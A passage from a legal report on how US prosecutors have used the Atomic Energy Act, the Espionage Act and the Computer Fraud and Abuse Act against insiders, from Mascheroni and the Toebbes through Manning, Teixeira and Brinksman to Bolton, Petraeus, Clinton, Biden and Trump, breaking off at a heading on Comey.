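Pedro Mascheroni, an Argentine-born physicist, worked on weapons design at Los Alamos from 1979 until the laboratory laid him off in 1988. His wife Marjorie was a technical writer there. He told the Associated Press that he believed in cleaner, cheaper and more reliable nuclear weapons and power. According to its *Ex-Los Alamos scientist to be sentenced in nuke spy sting* (2015), he began approaching other countries after the laboratory and then congressional staff rejected his ideas.

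The FBI sent Mascheroni an agent who posed as a Venezuelan official, and no real Venezuelan official took part. At meetings in March 2008, Mascheroni said he could help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years, using a hidden underground reactor to make plutonium and an open one above ground to generate power. That November he left a disk containing a 132-page plan, which Marjorie had edited, at an agreed hiding place (a dead drop). He asked for $793,000, a figure also reported in ExchangeMonitor's *Former Los Alamos Scientist Sentenced in Espionage Case*. The agent paid him at least $20,000, according to Federal Times' *FBI video DOE scientist attempts to sell nuclear secrets* (2015). Mascheroni delivered a second document in July 2009.

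The 2010 indictment charged the couple with communicating Restricted Data, and conspiring to do so, with intent to secure an advantage to a foreign nation. Section 2274(a) makes this an offence punishable by up to life in prison. Prosecutors had the evidence of purpose that they had lacked against Lee, because Mascheroni had written a weapons programme for Venezuela and asked to be paid for it. They also alleged that he told his wife he was doing the work for money, but that motive would have been a weak defence because he was selling Venezuela an advantage.

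The Mascheronis nevertheless pleaded guilty in June 2013 to a less serious version of the charges. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*, Pedro admitted communicating the data with reason to believe that they would be used to Venezuela's advantage, which is the test in section 2274(b) and carries a maximum sentence of ten years. He also admitted converting government property, keeping government records and lying to the FBI. Courthouse News reported that Marjorie pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy and seven of making false statements.

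Venezuela could not have used the documents, because they went straight to the FBI. The pleas could still satisfy the words "will be utilized", since the test in section 2274(b) is what the defendant had reason to believe. The agent had given the Mascheronis good reason to believe they were dealing with Venezuela.

In August 2014, Marjorie received a year and a day in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Worker Sentenced for Violating Atomic Energy Act* (2014). In January 2015, Pedro, then 79, received five years in prison.

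### The Toebbes and the submarine reactors

Jonathan Toebbe was a nuclear engineer in the Navy's reactor programme. His clearance came from the Defense Department, but it gave him access to Restricted Data. He sold information about the reactors of Virginia-class submarines, not nuclear weapons, but it was Restricted Data because the category also covers nuclear energy.

Toebbe approached a foreign government in April 2020, according to the Department of Justice's account of the complaint, by mailing it a sample of the data with instructions for buying more. The FBI learned of the package, and an undercover agent began writing to him, posing as that government's representative. In June 2021, after the agent had sent $10,000 in cryptocurrency, Toebbe left a memory card hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich at a dead drop in West Virginia. The agent paid another $20,000, and Toebbe sent the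 key to decrypt the card. In August he left a second card, in a chewing-gum packet in Virginia, for $70,000. The FBI arrested the couple on 9 October, after he had left another card in West Virginia.

Diana Toebbe kept watch at three of the drops, according to the Department of Justice. Her own work gave her no access to the data, but Section 2274 covers people who have access "lawfully or unlawfully", which could include access through a husband. Because she pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to argue the point.

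Both Toebbes pleaded guilty in February 2022 to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data. Their agreements set his sentence at between about twelve and a half and seventeen and a half years, and hers at no more than three years. Lee's agreement had similarly fixed his sentence and let him withdraw his plea if the judge refused it. Parker accepted Lee's agreement, but Judge Gina Groh rejected both of the Toebbes' in August 2022 because she thought the terms too lenient. The couple withdrew their pleas, then pleaded guilty to the conspiracy again under new agreements.

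On 9 November 2022 Groh sentenced Jonathan to 232 months and Diana to 262, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Wife Sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses*. Both terms exceed the ten-year limit in section 2274(b), so the convictions must have been under section 2274(a), which requires intent. Groh also fined Jonathan $45,700 and Diana $50,000, according to the Investigative Project on Terrorism's *US v. Toebbe et al*.

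Diana's sentence was more than seven times the maximum under the first agreement, and longer than that of her husband, who took the secrets. Groh noted that she had tried to put all the blame on him to avoid prison, ABC30 reported. Diana appealed within three weeks, despite her guilty plea, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Woman in submarine scam appeals conviction* (2022).

### Why prosecutors rarely use the Act

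Lee's lawyers told the court in 2000 that he was the first person ever charged under the Atomic Energy Act, and that Messemer had conceded this at a hearing. Messemer was not a very reliable source, but prosecutions over Restricted Data have certainly been rare.

The main reason is probably that the Espionage Act is easier to use. Prosecutors who charge an insider under section 793(e) with keeping a secret document give up a possible life sentence, but they avoid the question of intent that undid the case against Lee. As quoted in the indictment, the secrecy agreement Lee signed warned him about several sections of the Espionage Act but did not mention the Atomic Energy Act.

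Undercover operations make intent easier to prove, because someone who haggles with a supposed foreign official over the price of a reactor design leaves little doubt about whom he means to help. Section 2274 also suits these operations because it forbids disclosure to "any individual or person". Mascheroni and Toebbe therefore completed that crime when they delivered their disks and cards to an FBI agent. Section 794(a) of the Espionage Act requires a foreign recipient, so prosecutors could have charged only an attempt under it.

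Nuclear cases are also unusually risky to take to trial, since a defendant may need to discuss weapon designs to argue that they were already public. Reno and Freeh said that Parker's ruling on classified evidence would have crossed a limit on disclosure the government had set in advance. All three cases ended in guilty pleas, which protected the secrets but left judges few chances to interpret "acquires", "removes" or "will be utilized".

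Policy has also played a part. Lee's lawyers cited a former Justice Department official who had told *The Washington Post* that for twenty years the department did not prosecute civilians for mishandling secrets if their agency disciplined them severely and there was no evidence that the material had reached someone else. Los Alamos had already dismissed Lee. Charges under the Atomic Energy Act also need the Attorney General's approval. One of Lee's prosecutors told Parker that Reno had made the final decision on those counts.

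Counting these cases takes care because a conviction under the Atomic Energy Act need not involve secrets. Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer, received 24 months for violating the Act, but Courthouse News reported that the indictment concerned unauthorised help with producing nuclear material in China. Prosecutors also charge some attempts to breach nuclear secrecy under other laws. Charles Eccleston, a former Energy Department employee, received 18 months for an attempted email attack meant to compromise the computers of dozens of the department's staff, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Employee Sentenced to Prison*.

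### The offence that carries only a fine

A charge under section 2277, which punishes insiders who disclose Restricted Data, would have been much easier to prove against Pedro Mascheroni and Jonathan Toebbe. Mascheroni was a former employee of a contractor, and Toebbe worked for the Navy. Both knew they were passing Restricted Data to someone who was not authorised to receive it, and section 2277 requires nothing more. But the maximum sentence would have been a fine of $12,500, less than the FBI paid either man.

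The penalty is most likely so light because the offence is broad enough to cover unreleased information about civilian reactors. A reactor engineer could commit it by discussing a technical problem with a colleague she had reason to believe was not cleared for the details. A long prison term would be excessive for that, and Congress had already provided one in section 2274 for people who intend or expect to help a foreign country.

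Congress had a good opportunity to reconsider the penalty under section 2277 in the autumn of 1999, when the suspected theft of warhead secrets had been in the news for months. It passed a defence act that created a new agency to run the nuclear weapons programme. The act also raised the fine under section 2277, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, but added no prison term. Federal sentencing law classes an offence with no prison term as an infraction, its lowest grade.

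The difficulty with this explanation is that section 2277 treats very different disclosures alike. A designer who deliberately gives a warhead drawing to a newspaper, without intending to help another country, faces the same fine as the careless reactor engineer. As long as prosecutors can charge him under section 793(d) of the Espionage Act instead, they have little reason to use section 2277, and Congress has little reason to amend it.

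## Manning, Teixeira and Brinksman: cleared users who look beyond their duties

Wen Ho Lee copied weapons files from a computer system he was allowed to use, and none of his 59 counts came under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1984 federal law against computer misuse (18 U.S.C. § 1030). That Act comes closer than the Espionage Act or the Atomic Energy Act to punishing someone just for viewing a secret, but it is of limited use against employees who use their own passwords. In those cases prosecutors usually charge the leak under the Espionage Act and use the viewing as evidence.

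### The computer-access statute

Section 1030(a)(1), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, deals with government secrets. To convict someone under it, prosecutors must prove that the person:

- "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access";
- by doing so obtained "any restricted data", as the Atomic Energy Act defines it, or information that the government has determined, under an executive order or statute, to need protection "for reasons of national defense or foreign relations";
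- had reason to believe that the information "could be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation;
- willfully communicated it to someone "not entitled to receive it", or willfully kept it and failed to deliver it to the official entitled to it.

The maximum sentence is ten years, or twenty for someone with an earlier conviction under section 1030.

The provision covers classified information and Restricted Data. It extends to foreign relations, so it would protect a classified cable about a fishing dispute, which a prosecutor would struggle to bring within section 793. Unlike section 793(d) and (e) as usually read, it applies the "reason to believe" test even to documents.

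A clerk who guesses a colleague's password, reads a secret report and logs out has not violated section 1030(a)(1), because she has neither passed on the information nor kept a copy. The Energy Department's *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* reproduces an older version of the provision, which applied to anyone who obtained the information with intent or reason to believe that it "is to be used" for harm or foreign advantage. Under that version, as under section 793(b), a spy could be guilty before he told anyone anything. Congress substituted the present wording in 1996, which made the mental state easier to prove but added the requirement of communication or retention.

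Section 1030(a)(2)(B) is much simpler. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and so obtains "information from any department or agency of the United States". The information need not be secret, and the person need not keep it, disclose it or expect it to do harm. Reading it on a screen may be enough, since *United States v. Manning* (Campanella, 2018), an Army appeals court's opinion in Chelsea Manning's case, quotes a federal ruling that viewing material counts as obtaining it.

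The clerk who guessed the password has therefore probably committed a crime by the time she finishes reading. For a first offence she faces up to a year in prison, or up to five years if she acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

Most of the people in this report's cases did not need to guess a password. When someone logs in normally and then reads files her work does not require, whether section 1030 applies depends on what "exceeds authorized access" means.

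### Van Buren and the closed gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, used his own login to search a database for licence-plate information in exchange for money. His department allowed such searches only for law-enforcement purposes, and a court convicted him under section 1030(a)(2). In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three.

The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the word "so" in the statute's definition of exceeding authorised access, which covers people who use permitted access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" referred to the circumstances, which meant that an officer who broke a rule about purpose was no longer entitled to the information. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read it to mean only "by using a computer".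 Under that reading, an employee who may open Folder Y on his computer does not violate the Act by opening it for a bad reason, though he may violate it by getting into Folder X, which is closed to him.

In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021) compares the CFAA offence to trespass. The Court called its test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", under which a user is guilty only if they get past a closed gate.

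Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that a person is entitled to do something only when the proper grounds exist. On his reading, many cases would have depended on whether the user had a need to know. An official who opened a secret file out of curiosity would have lacked proper grounds and could have faced a year in prison. The majority's reading avoids that result. The definition applies throughout section 1030, so the ruling also limits subsection (a)(1), and a cleared employee who uses valid credentials to collect secrets for a foreign government might not violate that subsection. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider any gaps this left in the law on insiders, but noted that the espionage statutes already protect some of the information. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 1030 after October 2020.

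In a footnote that matters for classified systems, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can limit access or whether a contract or policy can do so too. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an employee who plays solitaire despite a rule that the computer is for business use does not violate the Act, but he might if the employer had banned everyone from opening the games folder, even without locking it.

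A need-to-know rule could fall on either side of that line. Obama's order defines need to know by the government function the information serves, which makes it look like the rule Van Buren broke. A written instruction never to open reports on Iran is more like the ban on the games folder. Kerr prefers a test based on authentication, such as a password check, under which neither rule alone would make access unauthorised.

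### Manning and the download program

Manning deployed to Iraq in October 2009 as an Army intelligence analyst, with an account on the military's Secret-level network. She sent WikiLeaks records of incidents in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars and about 700 assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. She also downloaded about 250,000 State Department cables and pleaded guilty to sending WikiLeaks more than 75 of them.

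Manning's account allowed her to read the cables, which made a charge under section 1030(a)(1) difficult. Prosecutors relied on her use of Wget, a program for downloading files in bulk, which she had put on her workstation without permission. Her lawyers called this theory "a red herring" in their *Defense Reply to Government Response to Renewed Defense Motion to Dismiss* (2012).

The military judge found the phrase "exceeds authorized access" ambiguous and adopted the narrower reading. She therefore disregarded why Manning wanted the cables and what Manning did with them, but convicted her on this charge because of how she had obtained them. Manning had signed a policy that banned unauthorised software, and she used Wget to bypass the State Department's portal and take the cables directly from its server.

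The Army appeals court upheld the conviction in May 2018. It read "so" to mean "in a manner", so the offence covered users who obtain permitted information by a forbidden method. It also held that the restriction did not have to be technical. The court wrote that if Manning had clicked through the portal seventy-five times, "this would present a different issue".

That concession shows that the charge had little to do with secrecy. Manning could have taken the same cables by hand and sent them to the same recipient without clearly violating section 1030. The court's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *Van Buren*, decided three years later, in which the government argued that "so" referred to a "particular manner or circumstance" and lost. The portal seems closer to what Kerr calls a speed bump than to a real barrier, because Manning could use it whenever she wanted, though prosecutors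 could still argue that it was a gate and that Wget bypassed it.

The access charge made little practical difference to Manning. The judge also convicted her on six counts under section 793(e) and five of stealing government property, but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. Manning had pleaded guilty to a military offence over the same cables, which the appeals court said would stand even if section 1030 did not apply. The judge sentenced her to 35 years, and President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017.

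Manning's searches mattered more as evidence of what she knew. Part of her job was to download incident reports and plot them on maps, so opening them proved little. Her job did not explain some of her other searches. She looked for material that WikiLeaks had asked for on its website. After learning from its chatroom that it was interested in a dispute between Britain, the Netherlands and Iceland, she searched the State Department's database for cables about it. She also read an Army counterintelligence report which concluded that WikiLeaks's publications could help insurgents and foreign forces. The appeals court relied on her training to show that she understood the risk, but reading such a report also makes it hard for a defendant to claim that she had no reason to believe the material could be used for harm.

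### Teixeira and the warnings

Jack Teixeira looked after computer systems for the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. His job gave him access to networks that held intelligence but did not require him to read it. AI companies' engineers and software on classified systems also have access to material that their work does not require them to read.

Teixeira's superiors ordered him on 15 September 2022 to stop "deep diving" into intelligence information, according to Air Force memos quoted by Good Morning America. A memo of 27 October recorded that he might be ignoring the order. His superiors repeated it, told him to concentrate on his own work and offered to train him for another role, but he declined the training. A third memo, dated 4 February 2023, recorded another incident. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after he had posted secret documents to a group of gamers on the chat platform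 Discord.

The *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* describes the first complaint against Teixeira, which included a charge of obtaining defence information under section 793(b). That section requires intent or reason to believe that the information will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation, which would have been difficult to prove if he was showing off to other gamers. In March 2024 he pleaded guilty to six counts of willfully keeping and transmitting defence information under section 793(e), none of which required such intent.

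At the plea hearing, prosecutors described what they would have proved at trial. Teixeira ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his job from January 2022 to April 2023, The Boston Globe reported. He posted pictures of some documents and his notes on others, and he carried on after two warnings not to take notes or search in depth.

None of the six counts punished the searches, but the searches helped the prosecution by making innocent explanations implausible. After September 2022, Teixeira could not easily claim that he thought a clearance entitled him to read anything on the network, or that he had copied the material for work. That is good evidence of willfulness, but it is incomplete because an order to stop reading intelligence does not cover posting it online. Prosecutors could use his training to fill that gap. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira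 sentenced to 15 years in US prison*, the judge noted that Teixeira had posted the documents despite extensive training and warnings about the penalties for disclosure.

Judge Indira Talwani sentenced Teixeira in November 2024 to 15 years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors promised not to bring further Espionage Act charges, and Teixeira agreed to answer officials' questions and return any sensitive material he still had, Good Morning America reported. The Air Force's inspector general had already found that he was poorly supervised. Talwani told him it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him.

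The order to stop gave prosecutors a better argument for charging Teixeira's searches themselves under section 1030 than they would have against most curious employees. Before *Van Buren*, some courts had held that a company could withdraw a user's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter, and the Congressional Research Service thought the Supreme Court's footnote in that case might leave room for those decisions. But Teixeira's superiors left his access in place, and an order to avoid "deep dives" and focus on his job sounds more like a limit on the purpose of his searches than a ban on opening particular folders.

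Military law is stricter because a service member can be punished just for disobeying a lawful order. The Air Force separately charged Teixeira with failing to obey a lawful order and with obstructing justice. Several of Manning's convictions were for violating Army regulations. A civilian contractor who ignored the same instructions would normally risk only his job and clearance.

An employee's need to know may also affect which subsection of the Espionage Act applies. If his duties do not call for a document, prosecutors can argue that he holds it without authority as soon as he prints it, which would bring him under section 793(e) rather than 793(d). Prosecutors have been inconsistent, charging Manning and Teixeira under (e) but Ian Brinksman under (d), even though they say he also went beyond his duties. The choice makes little difference to a defendant accused of passing secrets on.

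### Brinksman and the access logs

Brinksman joined a government agency in 2020 and moved in 2022 to one of its contractors, where he was a systems integration developer with a Top Secret clearance. The FBI arrested him on 23 October 2026, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Poulson (2026) identifies the agency as the CIA and the contractor as Deloitte in *CIA contractor granted pre-trial release due to lack of “fact-based evidence”*. Prosecutors allege that he passed secrets to a journalist he had a relationship with. Press reports identify her as Aída Chávez, who publishes the newsletter *Capital & Empire*. One of her articles described a CIA paper on the risk of civil war in Israel.

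The case against Brinksman rests largely on access records. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) summarises the FBI's affidavit. Investigators matched five of the newsletter's articles to five classified reports and checked database logs to see who had opened the reports. They also found that no more than six people had visited the newsletter's page from the government facility between March and October 2026. Brinksman was the only person they identified who had opened all five reports and viewed all five articles.

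Investigators then compared the times. Gosztola (2026), in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*, describes an alleged routine in which Brinksman opened a report, left the secure area, collected his phone from his car, called Chávez with his notes and went back to work. Building and phone records are said to support this account. In October, investigators also found a notebook on his desk with the corners torn from several pages.

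The database logs matter because access depends on need to know, and a systems developer has no obvious reason to read about Israeli politics. The same entries would have meant very little for a CIA analyst who specialised in Israel, because her work would explain why she opened the five reports. John Eisenberg, who heads the Justice Department's national security division, said Brinksman had "reached far outside his own duties" to get the information.

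However, a developer who was merely curious would have left the same log entries. The logs can show what Brinksman read and when, but not that he told anyone, and many people who read things they shouldn't keep quiet about them. If he knew that his job did not entitle him to the reports, a jury might more readily infer that he also knew he was not allowed to share them. That inference is reasonable, but a jury need not draw it. If the government alleges that he passed on the contents by telephone, it must also meet the "reason to believe" test for spoken information.

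The defence exposed some weak points at a hearing on 27 October. According to Poulson, an FBI agent could not say whether the articles had more than one source, or whether Brinksman and Chávez spoke more often on the days of the alleged leaks. The affidavit cites more than 800 calls or attempted calls between them in 2026, nearly three a day up to Brinksman's arrest, so a call soon after he opened a report could easily be a coincidence. If the author was his girlfriend, he also had an innocent reason to read every article.

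Searchers found no paper copies of classified documents at his home, and the examination of his devices had barely begun. The timing evidence would become much stronger if the building records showed that he went out to his car after opening each of the five reports but seldom did so on other days, because the defence would find that pattern hard to explain.

Magistrate Judge William Porter said the case resembled Henry Frese's more than any that prosecutors had cited. Frese, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was sentenced to 30 months in prison for leaking to his girlfriend, a journalist. In April 2018 a journalist asked whether he would discuss a certain topic with a colleague of hers. He then searched a classified system for the subject of a secret report, and spoke to her by telephone later the same day. Because his search followed a journalist's request, it is much stronger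 evidence of purpose than a search that merely falls outside someone's job.

Porter ordered Brinksman's release, and Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order the next day. Gosztola reported that prosecutors had argued Brinksman was dangerous because he held "a wealth of classified knowledge" that he could trade for money or for help in fleeing. Brinksman's lawyer, Geremy Kamens, replied that the same was true of everyone charged with this offence, so by that argument all of them would stay in jail. Brinksman went to live with his mother in Maryland, under location and computer monitoring.

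The release order forbids contact with Chávez, whom it calls a co-conspirator, unless a lawyer is present. That label recalls the theory used against Rosen and Weissman, that an outsider can share an official's guilt. By the end of October, however, prosecutors had announced no charge against her. They had charged Brinksman only by complaint, the step before an indictment, and no jury had heard any of the allegations.

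### Laatsch and the insider-threat office

Nathan Laatsch worked in information technology for the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which exists to catch employees who misuse their access. The FBI began investigating him in March 2025, after he sent an email offering classified information to a "friendly foreign government", according to Cullum (2026), in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. He wrote that he had a technical role supporting the agency's security office and found the Trump administration's recent actions "extremely disturbing". Because he explained his purpose in the email, prosecutors did not need to infer it from a log. The FBI arrested him that May, after he made a delivery at an agreed hiding place.

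On 26 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to transmitting national defence information to a foreign government. His political motives were not a defence, just as other motives had not been in *Gorin* and *Morison*. Nor was it a defence that the foreign government was friendly.

Need to know hardly matters to a charge under section 794(a), which applies whether a spy searched for the information outside his duties or handled it every day. Laatsch's email was better evidence of intent than any search history, and his job would have made it hard to claim that he did not know the rules. He faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*).

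## Bolton (2025–2026) and other senior officials: keeping secrets and handling them carelessly

John Bolton sent secrets to his wife and daughter but, unlike Laatsch, never offered them to a foreign government. As President Trump's national security adviser in 2018 and 2019, he wrote diary-like notes about his working days, including intelligence briefings and talks with foreign leaders, and shared them with the two women from personal accounts. According to the indictment, he shared more than a thousand pages.

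A hacker linked to Iran later broke into Bolton's email, which is how investigators first learned of the notes, according to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026). The intelligence agencies judged some of the contents to be Top Secret. Bolton's representative told the FBI about the hack in 2021 but, the indictment alleged, did not mention that the account held defence secrets.

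On 16 October 2025 a grand jury in Maryland charged Bolton with 18 counts under section 793(e), eight for transmitting national defence information and ten for keeping it. On 26 June 2026 he pleaded guilty to one retention count and told the court "I am sorry for it" (Diaz 2026, *John Bolton, former Trump national security adviser, pleads guilty*). He also agreed to pay $2.25 million, give up his federal retirement pay, answer intelligence officials' questions and do up to 100 hours of community service.

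### What "willfully retains" requires

Under section 793(e), a person who willfully keeps a secret report at home without authority can be convicted even if it stays in a locked drawer and nobody else ever reads it.

To convict someone of keeping secrets, prosecutors do not have to identify any recipient, because giving secrets away is a separate offence. They also do not have to prove that harm followed, although judges in Maryland must follow *Morison*, so a jury at trial would have had to find that disclosure of Bolton's notes could do damage. The Iranian hack was therefore irrelevant to his guilt, but it became central to the argument over his sentence. It also illustrates why Congress might punish people just for keeping secrets, since the government may not know where a secret is or who has seen it once it leaves a guarded building.

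Prosecutors usually find it hardest to prove that a defendant acted "willfully", meaning that he knew he was breaking the law. Bolton's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, told the court that Bolton had thought he was allowed to write diaries. Lowell called Bolton's conduct "careless" and "perhaps even reckless", according to the Associated Press's *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). An honest belief that he could keep the notes would have been a complete defence at a jury trial, but after his guilty plea it could only help to reduce the sentence.

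The defence would have been hard to sustain at trial. In June 2020 the government tried to stop Bolton from publishing his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*. The judge refused because copies had already gone out, but he wrote that Bolton had probably disclosed classified information in it. From then on, Bolton had good reason to suspect that his notes from the same job were classified too.

His case also raised a question that Edgar and Schmidt had asked in 1973, whether a secret that someone writes down in his own words is a "document" or only "information". Bolton wrote the notes himself, and they were not stamped official papers. If they counted only as information, prosecutors would also have had to satisfy the "reason to believe" test. At the sentencing hearing, prosecutor Thomas Sullivan argued that Bolton "had to know" the information could be used against the government if an enemy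 obtained it. That argument would have met that test, but because Bolton pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether his notes were documents or only information.

### Bolton's sentence

Prosecutors asked for five years in prison, the most the plea agreement envisaged, though the judge could impose more. They argued that Bolton had abused his access to gather material for a book and had in effect given secrets to Iran. Lowell asked for probation, citing Bolton's four decades of government service. Dozens of supporters, including former Vice-President Mike Pence, wrote to the court.

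On 4 December 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced Bolton, who was 78, to six months, telling him that probation would be "insufficient". Prosecutors had shown Chuang in a classified filing that some of the notes concerned the country's most closely protected secrets. Chuang described disclosing intelligence sources and methods as "perhaps the most egregious sin that can occur in the intelligence community", because it can get sources killed and discourage others from trusting the United States.

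Chuang also counted Bolton's expertise against him. Bolton had held senior security posts and should have understood the risks, and he had publicly criticised others, including Trump, for how they handled secrets. A long record of public service helps the defendant in most criminal cases, but in a retention case it also helps to prove that he knew the rules.

The Associated Press describes the $2.25 million as a fine, while ABC News describes it as a forfeiture that roughly matched Bolton's earnings from the memoir. Bolton must report to prison on 8 February 2027. Before the hearing ended, Chuang asked for an assurance that the administration would not hold Bolton in harsher conditions because of who he was. Sullivan said he could not speak for the Attorney General but saw no reason to expect that.

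### Petraeus and the lesser offence

Prosecutors can charge an official who takes secrets home under Section 1924 of Title 18, which is milder than the Espionage Act. It applies to federal officers, employees, contractors and consultants who obtain classified material through their jobs and knowingly remove it without authority, intending to keep it at an unauthorised location. Because the section covers classified information, a jury does not have to decide whether a document relates to the national defence. The maximum sentence was one year in prison until January 2018, when Congress raised it to five.

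David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, pleaded guilty under section 1924 in April 2015. He had filled eight notebooks while commanding American forces in Afghanistan, and they included the identities of covert officers, code words and accounts of discussions with the president. In August 2011 he lent them to Paula Broadwell, his biographer, with whom he had an affair. He then kept them at home, and in 2012 he falsely told FBI agents that he had never given her classified information. The judge sentenced him to two years' probation and fined him $100,000, more than double the fine prosecutors had recommended.

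Those facts could have supported much heavier charges. Broadwell was not entitled to see the notebooks, so lending them to her arguably violated section 793, and lying to the FBI is also a crime. In Petraeus's favour, her book contained none of the secrets, but section 793 did not require publication in his case or in Bolton's.

The plea caused resentment among people who had received no such offer. Lowell was at the time representing Stephen Kim, who was in prison for talking to a Fox News reporter. He wrote to the Justice Department to complain of a "profound double standard", saying that prosecutors had refused to let Kim plead guilty to the same minor offence. Sandy Berger, President Clinton's former national security adviser, had pleaded guilty to that offence, under section 1924, in 2005 after smuggling classified documents out of the National Archives. He served no time in prison.

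### Clinton and gross negligence

Hillary Clinton used a private email server for her work as Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013. The FBI found 110 emails, in 52 chains, that contained classified information when she or her correspondents sent them. Eight of the chains included Top Secret information. Very few of the emails had any classification marking.

On 5 July 2016 James Comey, then director of the FBI, said that Clinton and her staff had been "extremely careless" but that "no reasonable prosecutor" would bring a case. He said earlier prosecutions had involved some combination of willful mishandling, very large quantities of material that suggested intentional misconduct, disloyalty to the United States and obstruction of justice. The FBI had found none of these. The Attorney General closed the case the next day.

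Critics replied that section 793(f) does not require intent. It punishes a lawful holder who "through gross negligence" lets defence information leave its proper place, and "extremely careless" sounded to many people like the same thing. An early draft of Comey's statement had used the words "grossly negligent".

The Justice Department's inspector general explained the prosecutors' reasoning in a 2018 review. The prosecutors had studied the debates in Congress and the few earlier cases, and concluded that the subsection required conduct just short of willful. They found no evidence that Clinton or her staff had knowingly put classified information on an unclassified system. The inspector general considered their reasoning consistent with how the department had treated earlier cases, including its 2008 decision not to prosecute former Attorney General Alberto Gonzales for mishandling classified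 documents.

The prosecutors' reading fits the text poorly. Congress used "willfully" in subsections (d) and (e) but "gross negligence" in (f), so a test close to willfulness makes (f) largely redundant. The best argument for their caution is constitutional. In *Gorin* the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act largely because it required bad faith, and a conviction for carelessness alone would have invited a challenge on that ground. Comey told Congress that the government had charged gross negligence only once in the 99 years since the law passed. Clinton would have been an unusual defendant for reviving the charge, but the decision not to prosecute her also left junior officers, who lacked her lawyers, without clear guidance on what the subsection forbids.

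### What Hur thought a jury would believe about Biden

Robert Hur spent a year investigating classified papers found at Joe Biden's home and former office. He was a special counsel, a prosecutor whom the Attorney General appoints from outside the normal chain of command for a politically sensitive case. Hur reported in February 2024 that he had found evidence that Biden willfully kept and disclosed classified material after leaving the vice-presidency in 2017. But he recommended no charges because he did not think the evidence proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. He added that he would have reached the same conclusion even if Justice Department policy did not protect a sitting president from prosecution.

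The strongest evidence was a recording from February 2017 in which Biden, at a rented house in Virginia, told the ghostwriter of his memoir that he had "just found all the classified stuff downstairs". Agents later found secret documents about the war in Afghanistan in a box in his garage in Delaware. If those were the papers he meant, he knew he had them and did not return them.

Hur doubted that a jury would accept each step. Nobody could prove that the garage papers had ever been in Virginia. Even if they had, Biden might have noticed them and then forgotten, after eight years of seeing classified papers every day. His staff had reported the first documents themselves, and he had let agents search his homes, which people who are hiding something don't usually do. Hur expected jurors to see a "sympathetic, well-meaning, elderly man with a poor memory". Biden's lawyers objected to that phrase,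 but his memory mattered legally because a person who has forgotten a document is not willfully keeping it.

Biden had also kept handwritten notebooks containing classified information and read parts of them aloud to the ghostwriter. He told Hur they were his property. Hur thought a jury might accept that Biden believed this, because the government had known that Ronald Reagan took home diaries containing secrets after his presidency, and had neither demanded them back nor charged him.

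Bolton's claim about his diaries resembled Biden's, but Bolton was in a weaker position because the Reagan precedent concerned a former president. Bolton also put his notes on commercial email services as he wrote them, and he had already fought a court case over his memoir.

### The case against Trump

A federal grand jury in Florida indicted Trump in June 2023 over papers he had taken to Mar-a-Lago, his club and home, when his first term ended. The final version of the indictment charged him with 40 counts, 32 of them for retention under section 793(e). One of those 32 concerned a document marked Formerly Restricted Data, a category that the Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data offences do not cover.

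The allegations went well beyond possession. The National Archives had spent months asking for the papers. Prosecutors said that after a grand jury demanded them in May 2022, Trump had boxes moved so that his lawyer would not find the documents. In August the FBI searched the club and found more than 100 documents with classification markings. Refusing repeated requests for a document is strong evidence of willfulness, because someone who keeps being asked for it is unlikely to have forgotten it. Hur cited Trump's alleged refusal as the clearest difference between the two cases.

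Trump pleaded not guilty and argued that the Presidential Records Act had let him treat the papers as his personal property. Judge Aileen Cannon refused to dismiss the charges on that ground in April 2024. On 15 July she dismissed the whole case on another ground, finding that the Attorney General had no lawful power to appoint the special counsel, Jack Smith. Other courts had upheld such appointments, and the government appealed. After Trump won the November election, prosecutors dropped the appeal against him under the Justice Department's policy against prosecuting a sitting president, so no judge or jury decided whether he had willfully kept the documents. In January 2025 the department also dropped the appeal against his two co-defendants.

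### Comey and a conversation he did not have

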